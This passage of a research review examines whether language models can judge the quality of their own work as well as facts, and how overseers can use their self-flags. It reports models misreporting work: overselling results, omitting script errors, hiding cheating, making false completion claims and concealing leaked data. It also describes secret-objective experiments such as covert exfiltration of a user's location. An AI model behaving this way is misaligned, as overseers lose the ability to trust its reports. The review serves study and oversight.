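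Summaries of news articles gave a different result. The more a model's own summaries varied, the better they tended to match the human-written ones. Disagreement between models was only weakly associated with poorer summaries (correlation −0.21). However, the study's crude measure of quality counts words shared with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words gets a low score.

Other researchers measure only part of quality. *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport* (2025) scores summaries by how well the source supports them, so the doctor's summary would score well despite leaving out the fainting. *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2024) instead uses 31 measures, grouped into four aspects of quality. A finding that uncertainty predicts "quality" therefore means little unless we know which measure the researchers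 used.

*On Uncertainty Calibration and Selective Generation in Probabilistic Neural Summarization* (Zablotskaia, Phan and colleagues, 2023) reported that older summarising systems were often confident in poor summaries. Changing how the systems estimated probabilities made it easier to identify the summaries that should be withheld. Confidence can therefore partly indicate quality, but these systems predate today's chat models.

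Summaries also differ from trivia because many different summaries of the same source can be good. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) isolates this difference with 539 matched sets of questions. One version of a question has a single right answer. Another accepts several, such as either of the two main sides in the English Civil War. The study measures how much the answers improve when the most uncertain ones are removed, on a scale where 0 is no better than removing answers at random and 1 is perfect. These are averages for five models:

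| Method | One right answer | Several right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.58 | 0.42 |

All 16 methods in the study did worse when several answers were right. A model that can name both sides in the war may give one on some attempts and the other on the rest, which looks like doubt although every answer is correct. A summary can vary in far more ways, so variation may be an even worse guide to its quality. This problem comes from the task itself, so easier questions would not remove it.

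### Moving a detector from one task to another

Researchers can also train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether an answer is right, and then test it on another task without retraining. If the probe still works, the two tasks probably share a signal.

Two papers show how uneven the results are. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) takes probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and tests them on other datasets. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) transfers probes between trivia questions and inference tasks, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Its probes predict the outcome when a model checks its own answer. The table gives AUROCs, with a range where a result covers several models.

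| Probe trained on | Task it was tried on | AUROC after the move | AUROC of a probe trained on that task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | Science, common sense and fact-checking | 0.39–0.66 | 0.61–0.96 |
| Misconceptions | Questions about a passage | 0.18–0.47 | 0.99 |
| Trivia | Inference | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Inference | Trivia | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The result for questions about a passage is hard to explain by task difficulty alone. A harder task would pull the AUROC down towards 0.5, but these scores are below 0.5, which means the probe tended to score wrong answers higher than right ones. The task wasn't hard either, since a probe trained on it was almost perfect. The two probes used nearly unrelated patterns of activity.

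The failures don't match the division between facts and quality, though. Probes transferred poorly between misconceptions, science questions and fact-checking, which are all about facts. But a probe trained on inference worked well on trivia, even though inference is closer to judging faithfulness because it requires comparing two pieces of text. This transfer worked in only one direction.

Models also differ. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), probes were moved from one factual dataset to another. The probe for a Llama model kept 81% of its advantage over always giving the more common verdict, while those for Gemma and Qwen models lost all of theirs. A finding that the two abilities are separate in one model might therefore not hold for another.

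*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which probes transferred between similar tasks but not between very different ones. That study concluded that models have several distinct notions of truthfulness. But *The Confidence Manifold* and *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) report that training a probe on several datasets together helps it transfer. There seems to be a common signal that a probe can miss if it is trained on only one kind of question. For instance, a probe trained on misconceptions might learn a quirk of how people phrase popular myths.

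A probe can predict whether a model will write a correct program before the model writes anything. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on a small Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.66 for predicting from prompt length. The probe was trained on programming problems, so the result doesn't show whether a detector of factual errors could also predict whether code is correct. In the closest test, by Kadavath and colleagues, a predictor trained on trivia beat chance on programs but did much worse than one whose training included programs.

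### Training one kind of self-knowledge

A further test is to improve one ability and see whether the other improves too. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to estimate the chance that its answers to trivia questions were wrong. They first had the model answer each question several times, measured how much the answers differed in meaning, and converted this into a probability of error. The closer the model's own estimate was to that probability, the higher its reward. For comparison, they trained another copy with a reward based on the Brier score, which used only whether each answer was right. They then tested both copies on school maths, which neither had seen in this training.

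| Version | ECE, trivia | AUROC, trivia | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42% | 0.52 | 32% | 0.54 |
| Untrained, but reasons first | 34% | 0.66 | 22% | 0.62 |
| Trained on right and wrong | 16% | 0.83 | 33% | 0.67 |
| Trained on variation in answers | 7% | 0.82 | 3% | 0.67 |

After training, the model stated more realistic levels of confidence on maths, but became only slightly better at telling which of its maths answers were wrong. Its calibration error on maths fell from 32% to 3%. The trained copies reason before they give an estimate, so the fairest comparison is with the untrained model when it also reasons first. Compared with that baseline, training raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.82 on trivia, but only from 0.62 to 0.67 on maths. The improvement in calibration also depended on the training method, since the copy trained on right and wrong was as badly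 calibrated on maths as the untrained model.

Unlike a trivia answer, which depends on knowing a fact, a maths solution is finished work that has to be judged by inspecting its steps. But the experiment scored only the final answers, so it doesn't show whether the training would help a model notice that a solution was correct but badly explained.

Training can also fail to transfer between two tests of the same ability. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) compares asking a model how confident it is in one answer with asking which of two questions it is more likely to get right. Training on one task improved performance on that task but did not reliably help with the other. Training on both together improved performance more broadly.

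That result limits what we can conclude from failed transfer. In both tasks, a model reports what it knows, and few people would call them separate abilities. If training on one doesn't carry over to the other, then failed transfer from trivia to essays would not prove that judging facts and judging quality require different kinds of self-knowledge. Successful transfer would be more informative. If training on trivia made a model better at predicting which of its summaries a panel of doctors would reject, the improvement would be hard to explain without some shared ability.

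### Why there might be two abilities

In July 2026, Liu and colleagues wrote that they knew of no work on whether a single general mechanism underlies models' self-monitoring, or on whether the answer depends on the kind of self-monitoring. They cited early evidence that self-monitoring varies between subjects, but this came from the M-ratios that Cacioli withdrew. The probe studies from October and November 2026 are relevant to whether there is a general mechanism, but mostly for factual correctness.

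The first argument for two separate abilities is that the two judgements require different things. A model can doubt a date because it gave the date a low probability, or because it gives different dates when asked again. When a summary leaves out a side effect, the model has neither sign and can notice the omission only by applying a standard of what a doctor needs. How much easier it is to check something than to produce it also varies between facts, calculations and prose.

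Several results fit this view. Signs of factual doubt are much less useful when a question has several good answers, even if the subject and format stay the same. On news summaries, one of those signs was associated with better summaries. Effort predicts performance better on reasoning tasks, while confidence predicts it better on recall, which suggests that models have more than one source of information about their performance. In the experiments on speakers, people knew exactly what they meant but misjudged how well they had communicated it.

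But probes often fail to transfer even among factual tasks. If there were exactly two abilities, probes should fail only between factual tasks and other work. These failures suggest either that there are many abilities or that probe transfer is a poor way to count them. The two-ability view also doesn't easily explain why transfer from inference to trivia succeeds, or why models are lenient towards their own work when judging both facts and code.

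### How one ability could look like two

The opposing view is that a model has one general ability to judge whether it has done well, and that quality is harder to judge than facts. A model that can easily tell whether it knows a capital city may struggle to tell whether an essay is persuasive. Differences between scores would then reflect the difficulty of the tasks more than separate abilities in the model.

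This view accounts for many of the gaps. Marks for essays and summaries are less consistent than answer keys for trivia, so even a perfect judge would score lower on them. Models also have habits, such as withdrawing everything, that can hide what they detect. Training probes on several datasets revealed a common signal, and an improvement in calibration on trivia carried over to maths. Both findings fit this view.

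If one model were clearly better at judging facts and another at judging quality, like the invented Models C and D, that reversal would be strong evidence against a single ability. Cacioli's results contain reversals between domains, but they aren't convincing. GLM-5 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by 59 points to 56 on social understanding and lost by 0 to 52 on factual claims. The three-point lead depends on a handful of errors by GLM-5, so it could easily be chance. Both domains also use right-or-wrong questions, so even a clear reversal between them would not have compared judging facts with judging quality.

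The probe that rated wrong answers above right ones is harder to reconcile with the one-ability view, because difficulty could make its scores uninformative but not reverse them. A defender of that view can reply that a probe is a researcher's instrument, not the model's own judgement, so it may have learned a superficial pattern while the model used something more general. That is possible, but then probes are also weak evidence for a common ability.

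Difficulty also doesn't explain why a signal becomes less useful when a question accepts more than one answer. If a question asks for a side in the English Civil War, knowing either one is enough, so the question is if anything easier. A single ability would have to include some way to tell harmless variation from ignorance, and the methods tested could not do this well.

A third possibility fits more of the results than either view. A model may draw on several sources of information, such as the probability of a name, the effort a problem takes and the match between a summary and its source, but use a shared process to reach and state a verdict. The separate sources would explain why a probe or a training method often works on one task and not another. The shared process would explain why a model judges both facts and code more leniently when they are placed in its own turn, and why training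 can make confidence more realistic on a new task without making errors much easier to find. This is an inference from separate studies, and it leaves open how much of the shared process applies to judging whether a summary would serve a doctor well.

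## When a model can see that its work is weak, does it say so?

A model often doesn't say its work is weak until someone asks. Users have seen models hand over unfinished or faulty work without a warning, then correctly describe the fault when asked a simple question. Similarly, a model can sound certain about a factual claim despite internal signs of doubt.

### Doubt about facts that never reaches the text

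If a model says in half its attempts that parliament passed a law in 1954, and in the other half that it was 1956, any single answer ought to sound hesitant. Yona, Aharoni and Geva turned this idea into a measure in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024). For each claim in an answer, they compared how decisively the model worded it with how confident the model was. They judged confidence by how consistently the model gave the same answer when asked again:

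score = 1 − average over claims of |decisiveness − confidence|

Both quantities run from 0 to 1. The statement "Parliament passed the law in 1954" has a decisiveness of about 1, so if the model's confidence is 0.5, the score is 0.5. At the same confidence, "It may have been 1954, but I'm not sure" might have a decisiveness of 0.5 and a score of 1. The score also falls when the model hedges an answer that it gives every time. The models of the time, which are now old, did poorly.

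Liu, Yona and colleagues found in *MetaFaith* (2025) that later models still largely failed to express their doubts accurately. Ordinary prompts helped only a little, and some methods for matching a model's confidence to its accuracy made its wording reflect its doubts less faithfully. The two aims conflict when a model is sure of a false answer, because hedging would suit the answer's accuracy but misrepresent the model's confidence. Prompts based on human metacognition improved the match between wording and confidence by up to 61%, which suggests that models can express more of their doubt than they usually do.

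Models may need to learn to say so, because the words don't follow automatically from the internal signal. For *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model only on Classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early twentieth century. It had no chat training, so nobody had taught it to say when it didn't know something. The researchers gave it 92 descriptions of real historical events, 92 of invented ones, and 92 that added an invented act to a real event. In one example from the last group, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination, as he really did, and then presents the art of flying.

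They measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a model finds a text less probable:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of ln p)

Here N is the number of words or word fragments in the text, and p is the probability the model gave each one. Perplexity averaged 31 for real events, 75 for invented ones and 133 for the mixtures, so the model's probabilities reflected some knowledge of history. But phrases such as "I do not know" appeared less often in its responses to unfamiliar questions (3.5%) than in its responses to familiar ones (8.3%). This difference comes from seven snapshots of one training run, so Chen and colleagues treat it as suggestive. In the old texts, ministers often profess ignorance out of politeness before giving a detailed answer, and the model had apparently learned to do the same.

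They also tested seven English and Japanese models. Perplexity separated real from invented events in six of the eight models, but none of the eight learned to express uncertainty. This doesn't explain why a chat assistant doesn't voice doubt, because a model that only continues text has no user to warn, and assigning a low probability to someone else's sentence is different from doubting its own answer. For chat models, the researchers cite an earlier finding that the human preferences used in training are biased against hedged text. Tests that reward guessing also discourage models from expressing uncertainty.

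### Finished work with the problems left out

Ryan Greenblatt described similar silence about finished work in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt had mostly been using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long projects that ran without supervision. The models oversold their results, played down or omitted problems, and claimed to have finished when they clearly hadn't. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks, and on tasks that software couldn't easily check.

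In one case, Greenblatt asked a model to set up some new computers with an existing script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the model reported only that the task was done. When Greenblatt found that the machines didn't work and asked about it, the model already had the explanation.

In another case, each question in a set was supposed to take several steps to answer, but the first version included the result of a middle step, like asking for the mayor of the city where someone was born and naming the city. When asked to show some examples, the model presented a neatly formatted sample without mentioning the problem. It identified the flaw immediately when asked whether there were any issues.

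The omissions could also waste a lot of work. Greenblatt had several models try different ways to raise a score, then asked another model to merge their methods and describe the differences. One method raised the score by blatant cheating. The merging model didn't flag this clearly, although a careful reader could have worked it out from the details in its summary. When Greenblatt asked, the model immediately confirmed the cheating.

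Greenblatt virtually never saw a model say that it might have done a job badly. He attributes the pattern mainly to training on tasks that are hard to grade. If a grader can't easily tell whether a model has finished the difficult part of a job, skipping that part and not mentioning it may earn more reward than attempting it and visibly failing. Models would then learn to make their work look successful. Greenblatt compares this behaviour to motivated reasoning in people and doesn't think it is deliberate sabotage.

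This evidence comes mostly from one user's experience and includes few counts. Greenblatt says that his unusual projects probably make the problem more common and more visible. The models are also no longer current. He gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable work, and a 45% chance that it would virtually disappear. But he thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work may be little easier than doing it.

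A reader who replied on Redwood Research's site had seen related behaviour in AI Village, a project in which AI agents carry out set tasks. Some had cheated in a hacking challenge by simply marking the tasks as completed. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that later model's system card (the company's report on its tests of the model), lists further cases. Claude had said it was looking after some proposed code changes when it wasn't, and had fabricated a verification.

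Greenblatt had not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, but one of his own cases comes close. He set up a model so that it could stop only after printing a statement that it had thoroughly completed the task and a checklist. The model sometimes printed the statement when it was untrue.

### Misreporting or inability?

Another reader asked how to distinguish a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it accurately. The reader added that recognising a missing ability is itself an ability, which current models largely lack. Greenblatt concedes that many of his examples could involve either problem.

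The simplest test is to ask the model directly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model reports on 100 jobs that each contain a serious fault, and mentions the fault in 20 reports. When asked afterwards whether anything is wrong, it correctly describes the fault in those 20 cases and 65 others. It could detect those 65 faults but didn't report them. It missed the remaining 15 even when asked, which suggests that it couldn't detect them.

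Some of the 65 may not be misreporting, because the question may have prompted the model to check something it hadn't checked before. The failed script is therefore stronger evidence than the flawed questions. Its error messages had appeared while the model was working, but the model might have noticed the flaw in the questions only when Greenblatt asked about it.

The question can also create false alarms. Greenblatt found that models sometimes took a request to look for issues as a hint that there was one, and once a model repeatedly asked him where the issue was when there was none. Researchers therefore need to ask the same question about sound work and have the model name any fault it reports. If a model reported serious faults in 60 of 100 sound jobs, its 85 correct descriptions would be much less impressive.

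A second test is to ask again in a fresh context. The model should get the original request, the finished work and the log of what happened, but not its own report, which might persuade it that all is well. The results for a fault that the model didn't mention unprompted could fall into these patterns:

| Finds the fault when asked in the original conversation | Finds it in a fresh context | Likely explanation |
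|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model can detect the fault, but didn't look for it or didn't report it |
| No | Yes | The original conversation made the model more lenient, or it was keeping to its earlier account |
| No | No | The model can't detect the fault, or doesn't count it as one |

A narrower question can separate the two explanations in the last row. If the doctor's model reports no fault in its summary, the doctor could ask whether the trial report mentions any harms the summary leaves out. If the model then names the fainting, it can compare the two texts but didn't treat the omission as a fault. If it still answers "no", it has failed to detect the omission, assuming the answer is sincere.

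Researchers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before its report. If the reasoning discusses a failed test that the report omits, an inability to recognize the failure is not a plausible explanation for the omission. Reasoning that doesn't discuss the test is only weak evidence that the model missed the failure, because a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that affects its answer.

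Another approach is to keep the work the same and change who asks about it, since what a model can detect shouldn't depend much on its audience. Greenblatt reports that when an AI reviewer pointed out unfinished work, models often made excuses, such as a lack of time when there was no time limit. They responded much better when a human user even hinted that something needed doing. If a controlled experiment confirmed this difference, an inability to detect unfinished work would be a poor explanation for the excuses.

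The errors Greenblatt saw nearly always made the model's work look better than it was. A model that was simply poor at judging its work should sometimes report a failure that hadn't happened. But a model that was lenient towards its own work would also make mostly flattering errors, even if it reported its judgement sincerely.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured

The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes an Anthropic test close to these designs. Claude models solved problems using the company's internal data, and the testers made the access permissions easy to breach so that a model could come across the answers. The analysis covers only cases in which a model saw leaked information. The testers checked whether the model volunteered this in its final summary, whether its reasoning discussed hiding it, and whether it admitted it in reply to a follow-up question.

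When asked, the models admitted in the vast majority of cases that they had found leaked data. But only Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 reported it without being instructed to, and Mythos 5 failed to report it in about 25% of cases even when the instructions explicitly asked. The testers saw reasoning about concealment in only a few cases, and these were fairly harmless, such as a model working out how to ignore the leaked data.

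When the testers also tried instructions that described using leaked information as "cheating", all the Claude models became less likely to mention using it. The label is very unlikely to have made the leak harder to detect, so the models seem to have changed what they reported. But some of the drop might have come from models that decided to ignore the leak and so had nothing to report.

In another test in the same card, Anthropic gave models the record of a coding session with clear signs of failure, such as failing tests or unbuilt features. The user then asked for a summary, sometimes neutrally and sometimes after remarking that the model seemed to have done a great job. The testers counted how often the models failed to disclose the problems. Digital Applied (2026) reports the card's rate as 4.6% for the new model and 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus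 4.8 but much better than the other Claude models.

That is a large improvement, but the sessions came from earlier training runs, so the model was summarising work it hadn't done. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that it might be more lenient towards its own. The sessions were also shorter than those where Anthropic had seen similar failures in real use. On the other hand, the testers had picked sessions in which the original model misled the user, which should have made the test harder. Anthropic expects the test to predict how models compare in real use, which is a weaker claim than saying real users would see a rate of 4.6%.

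The failures were also easy to see. A model that reports a failed test may still not mention that the design it produced is clumsy or that its summary omits information a doctor needs.

Models can also disclose a problem only partially. In a third test, Anthropic gave models data to analyse with existing code that contained a flaw. One program counted people with no recorded age as zero years old. Opus 4.8 corrected this and explained the change. Mythos 5 warned that the zeros lowered the averages, but it called the treatment a "convention" and left it in place. Both models identified the flaw in every case in this test, but Mythos 5 was less explicit that the flaws were mistakes. A score for whether a model mentions a problem can miss differences in how clearly it does so.

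The same card includes a simpler check on whether models report what they did. Users asked a model to run code or read a file when it had no tool for doing so. Mythos 5 avoided inventing a result in 87% of cases, and Opus 4.8 in 95%. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5 generally tends to attempt an answer rather than decline.

Neither Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 nor its September *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 has a separate section on summaries of coding sessions. The September card does report that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. However, the model declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, and gave both more right and more wrong answers. This hints that candour about unfinished work and candour about not knowing facts can change independently, although the results come from different tests,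 and declining less often doesn't show that the model had become worse at detecting its doubts.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. The instructions couldn't tell a model which file was missing, so the model must have been able to find this out for itself. They may have made it report something it had already detected, or look back over the session before writing its report.

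Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no bright line" between ignoring a mistake and missing it. It treats a lack of diligence as a possible alignment failure because, as models get better at spotting errors, they become more likely to have ignored a mistake than missed it. This reasoning is sound for a failed test or a missing file, but less clearly so for a poor summary, because a model that can find bugs may not know what a doctor needs from it.

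### Training a model to own up

If a model detects faults but doesn't report them, a developer could train it to admit them. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) did this in *Spilling the Beans*, using a method they call *self-report fine-tuning*. They collected 385 school-level factual questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, removed duplicates, and had Claude Sonnet 4 check the answers. They then trained GPT-4.1 on 770 examples, two for each question. In one, the model gives the right answer and, when the user asks whether it was true, confirms that it was. In the other, it gives the wrong answer and, when asked, admits that it was false.

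The test was very different from the training. GPT-4.1 carried out long tasks for a user while following secret instructions it was told not to reveal. In one task, it planned a day trip and secretly sent the user's location to an outside email address. In another, it booked flights for visitors but used only American Airlines, even though this cost far more. The researchers then questioned it about its objectives, along with models that had no secret instructions.

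| | Ordinary GPT-4.1 | After self-report training |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for admitting a secret objective | 0 | 0.98 |
| Details of the objective revealed, by task | 0% | 28–100% |

In at most 1% of cases, the trained model confessed to an objective it didn't have. The training changed what the model admitted but left it just as able to carry out the secret instructions. Questioning worked best when it started with a choice between two statements and moved on to open questions. Starting with open questions led to more denials.

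The method reduces factual accuracy because it deliberately trains a model to answer some simple questions wrongly. The loss didn't extend far beyond those questions. The trained model scored lower on three difficult benchmarks because it often gave short answers without reasoning, but it matched the original when told to reason step by step. When a developer's instructions conflicted with a user's, it followed the developer's 61% of the time, down from 72% before training. Li and colleagues think this change probably contributed to the confessions, since confessing meant disobeying an order to keep quiet, but they doubt it was the main cause.

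They could avoid these side effects by leaving the working model alone and questioning a trained copy about the record of the original's work. The copy detected secret objectives slightly less well and revealed fewer details, but still did far better than the untrained model.

A secret instruction is also unusually easy to report, because it is written in the prompt. The researchers counted a confession as correct if the model had received the instruction, even if it had failed to carry it out. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the training would make a model admit to a badly organised report. Questions about harm worked less well than questions about hidden objectives, partly because some objectives, such as booking overpriced flights, were undesirable but not obviously harmful. A model can be willing to describe what it did without considering it a fault.

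### Faults that a candid model would still miss

Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows how much the method depends on what a model believes. They chose very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. They trained one copy to make admissions that matched the truth, calling its favoured answer false and the right answer true, and another to make admissions that matched its beliefs, calling the favoured wrong answer true.

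The first copy mostly failed to confess its secret objectives later, while the second recovered much of the original effect. Learning to contradict its beliefs didn't make the model candid, even when the contradictions were true. A candid report states what the model believes, so if the model wrongly believes its work is sound, the report will repeat the error.

Training a model to admit more faults doesn't help it detect them. Suppose a model writes 100 trial summaries, and 30 of them leave out a serious harm. The model can detect 10 of these omissions but can't distinguish the other 20 summaries from the 70 sound ones. If it is perfectly candid, it flags the 10 it detects. If training pushes it to admit more, it can only flag some of the other 90 at random. Flagging half of them would add 45 flags, of which about 10 would be right and 35 would be false alarms.

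Current models also make errors of judgement that they don't detect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's assessment of reports that biologists produced with help from Claude Mythos 5.2. The assessment found that the model was poorly calibrated about novelty and overestimated how new a minor variation on existing work was. If the model believes such an idea is original, asking it to be more honest about its weaknesses won't make it say otherwise.

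Developers can train a model to notice weaknesses in its work as well as to admit them, but training it to notice them takes different data. Jenane and colleagues rewarded a model according to an answer key, which made it better at telling which of its trivia answers were wrong. To train a model to notice omissions in its trial summaries, someone would first have to read the trials and mark which missing facts a doctor needed.

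## What can an overseer rely on when models flag their own weak work?

The simplest way to use flags is to have a model do many tasks and let people review mainly the work it flags. How much this helps depends on which faults the model can flag. If it mostly flags doubtful facts, reviewers will correct many false statements, but most misleading reports will reach readers without a warning.

### A thousand reports

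In a made-up example, a model writes 1,000 reports. Of these, 100 contain a factual error, 100 are true but misleading, like the doctor's summary, and 800 are sound. The model flags 130 reports, and a person reviews each one and corrects any faults.

| | All reports | Flagged and reviewed | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| True but misleading | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Sound | 800 | 40 | 760 |
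| Total | 1,000 | 130 | 870 |

If the reviewers had picked 130 reports at random, they would have found about 26 weak ones and missed 174 among the other 870. Using the flags, they miss 110. Almost all of this improvement is in reports with factual errors, of which they miss 30 instead of 87. They miss 80 misleading reports instead of 87, so the flags do little better than chance there.

A reader who receives an unflagged report can therefore be more confident of its facts, since the chance of a factual error has fallen from 10% to 3.4%. But the chance that the report is misleading has fallen only from 10% to 9.2%.

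*Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, analyses a similar arrangement in which a quick screen decides which work gets a full review. The share of work that goes to review is

share reviewed = π × r + (1 − π) × f

where π is the share of work that needs correcting, r is the share of faulty work that the screen sends on, and f is the share of acceptable work that it sends on by mistake. In the example, π is 0.2, r is 0.45 and f is 0.05, which gives 0.13, or 130 reports. The faulty work that skips review is π × (1 − r), which is 0.11, or 110 reports.

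A company that measured only the overall detection rate of 45% would not know that the rate was 70% for one fault and 20% for the other. The false-alarm rate also matters more when faults are rare. If only 20 of the 1,000 reports were weak, the reviewers would still receive 49 sound reports at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Flags could even let more misleading reports through if people stop reading unflagged work carefully. Suppose that before the company used flags, reviewers skimmed every report and caught a quarter of the weak ones, 25 with factual errors and 25 that were misleading. If they now skip the unflagged reports, they catch 70 with factual errors but only 20 that are misleading. They catch more weak reports overall, but fewer of the misleading ones, which are harder for readers to notice.

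### What each ability is good for

A model can use its factual uncertainty to decide when to look something up or decline to answer. If it doubts the year of a treaty, it can search for the date, and if the search fails, it can say it doesn't know. The doubt concerns one claim, and resolving it usually takes little effort.

A model can use output self-evaluation to decide when to revise its work or ask someone to review it. If the doctor's model recognises that its summary omits harms, it can go back to the trial report and add the fainting. If it can't tell whether a mild side effect belongs in a one-paragraph summary, it can ask the doctor. A search engine would be little help, because the answer depends on what the doctor needs.

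A model also needs a rule for when its doubts justify taking up a person's time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive one from two costs. If a review costs c_r and an uncorrected mistake costs c_m, a model that is right with probability p should ask for a review when

p < 1 − c_r / c_m

A model should ask for a review when the average time lost by going ahead, (1 − p) × c_m, exceeds the time a review takes, where p is its chance of being right and c_m is the time needed to fix a mistake. If a review takes ten minutes and a mistake takes forty minutes to fix, the model should ask whenever p is below 75%. A model with a 60% chance of being right should therefore ask, because going ahead would lose 16 minutes on average. If it overestimates that chance as 80%, it will go ahead and lose an average of six minutes more than the review would have taken.

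DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as whether a guest cancelled a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. A model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the decision to a person. In most tests, the prompt included a simple statistical rule and how often that rule was right in similar cases.

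The models differed widely in when they handed decisions to a reviewer. GPT-5-mini handed over half its decisions when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%. A company that replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano could overwhelm its reviewers, even if the two models were equally accurate.

The researchers also removed the accuracy figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its choices. Models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% against an actual 78%, but this average hid large errors in opposite directions. Its errors in individual conditions ranged from a 38-point underestimate on loans to a 27-point overestimate on whether people would find a comment toxic.

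Training helped Qwen3.5-9B apply the rule but not judge how likely its predictions were to be right, which the rule requires. After training on worked examples of the cost calculation, it made the right choice almost every time, even on the film ratings, which were not in its training. However, the prompt supplied that probability. Without it, the model made up a figure, and its share of right choices fell to about 84%.

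A second look is only useful if it can change the decision. *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026) tested a model that decided which medical papers belonged in a review of the research. The model hedged on about 22% of papers on average, and the same model then reviewed those papers again with extra information from a separate statistical model. Some of its doubts may have been reasonable, since it hedged more in the collection with more relevant papers, but the second pass didn't change any decisions.

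### Why success with facts is not enough

The cost rule works for quality as well as facts if p is the right probability. For the doctor's summary, p should be the chance that the summary would serve the doctor's purpose. If the model instead uses its 98% confidence that every statement is true, p is well above the 75% threshold, and the model sends the summary without asking for a review. That confidence may be perfectly calibrated, but a summary with no false statements can still fail to serve the doctor's purpose.

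A company could easily miss this mistake because factual errors are easier to check for than misleading writing. If it fact-checked a sample of the 870 unflagged reports, it would find errors in about 3.4% of them and might reasonably decide that the flags were working. The fact-check would not detect the misleading reports, which are the larger problem. If the model improved until it flagged all 100 factual errors, the fact-check would find no errors, but 80 misleading reports would still go out.

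If the two abilities reliably improved together, a model's success at judging what it knows would be some evidence that it can also judge the quality of its work. Existing experiments neither establish this link nor rule it out, so an overseer needs to measure each ability separately.

### When AI does the research

This matters a lot when AI companies use models for AI research, because much of that work is hard to check. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study of Anthropic by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Lorica notes that much of the evidence comes from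 tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far it applies to messier work.

In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and on a more open-ended research task. The model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. On the open-ended task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. A study that measures the wrong thing can mislead even if every number in it is correct. In September, METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, but progress on such tasks doesn't show that a model has become better at deciding what to measure.

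Errors by AI research tools are easier to expose when a person can check the work against a source. During the work for *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of overconfidence in language models, AI tools silently altered an answer key, invented a quotation and fabricated a summary of a code review. Manual checks caught all of these before publication. A model's poor choice of how to measure success is harder to catch because there is no original to compare it with.

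Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argues that honest mistakes of this kind may be the harder problem. Dai is concerned with alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. An AI could do this research badly because it prioritizes appearing to succeed over succeeding, or because it tries hard but isn't good enough. The first fault shows up even on fairly easy tasks, where users notice it and complain. The second may appear only on the hardest problems, where the AI's solutions look good to both people and the AI itself.

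On this argument, training models to stop overselling easy work, a visible fault, could make their sincere mistakes more dangerous. People would then have good reason to trust the models' reports, and might extend that trust to work the models wrongly believe is sound. Training a model to be candid wouldn't correct those mistakes.

There is a case for the opposite ranking. A model that wants to hide its faults may put them where reviewers rarely look, while the location of honest mistakes doesn't depend on where reviewers look. Reviewers who check work at random and can recognise honest mistakes will find them about as often as they occur. Dai's argument is therefore strongest where the reviewers wouldn't recognise the mistake either. Dai presents it as a possibility and doesn't estimate how common such mistakes are.

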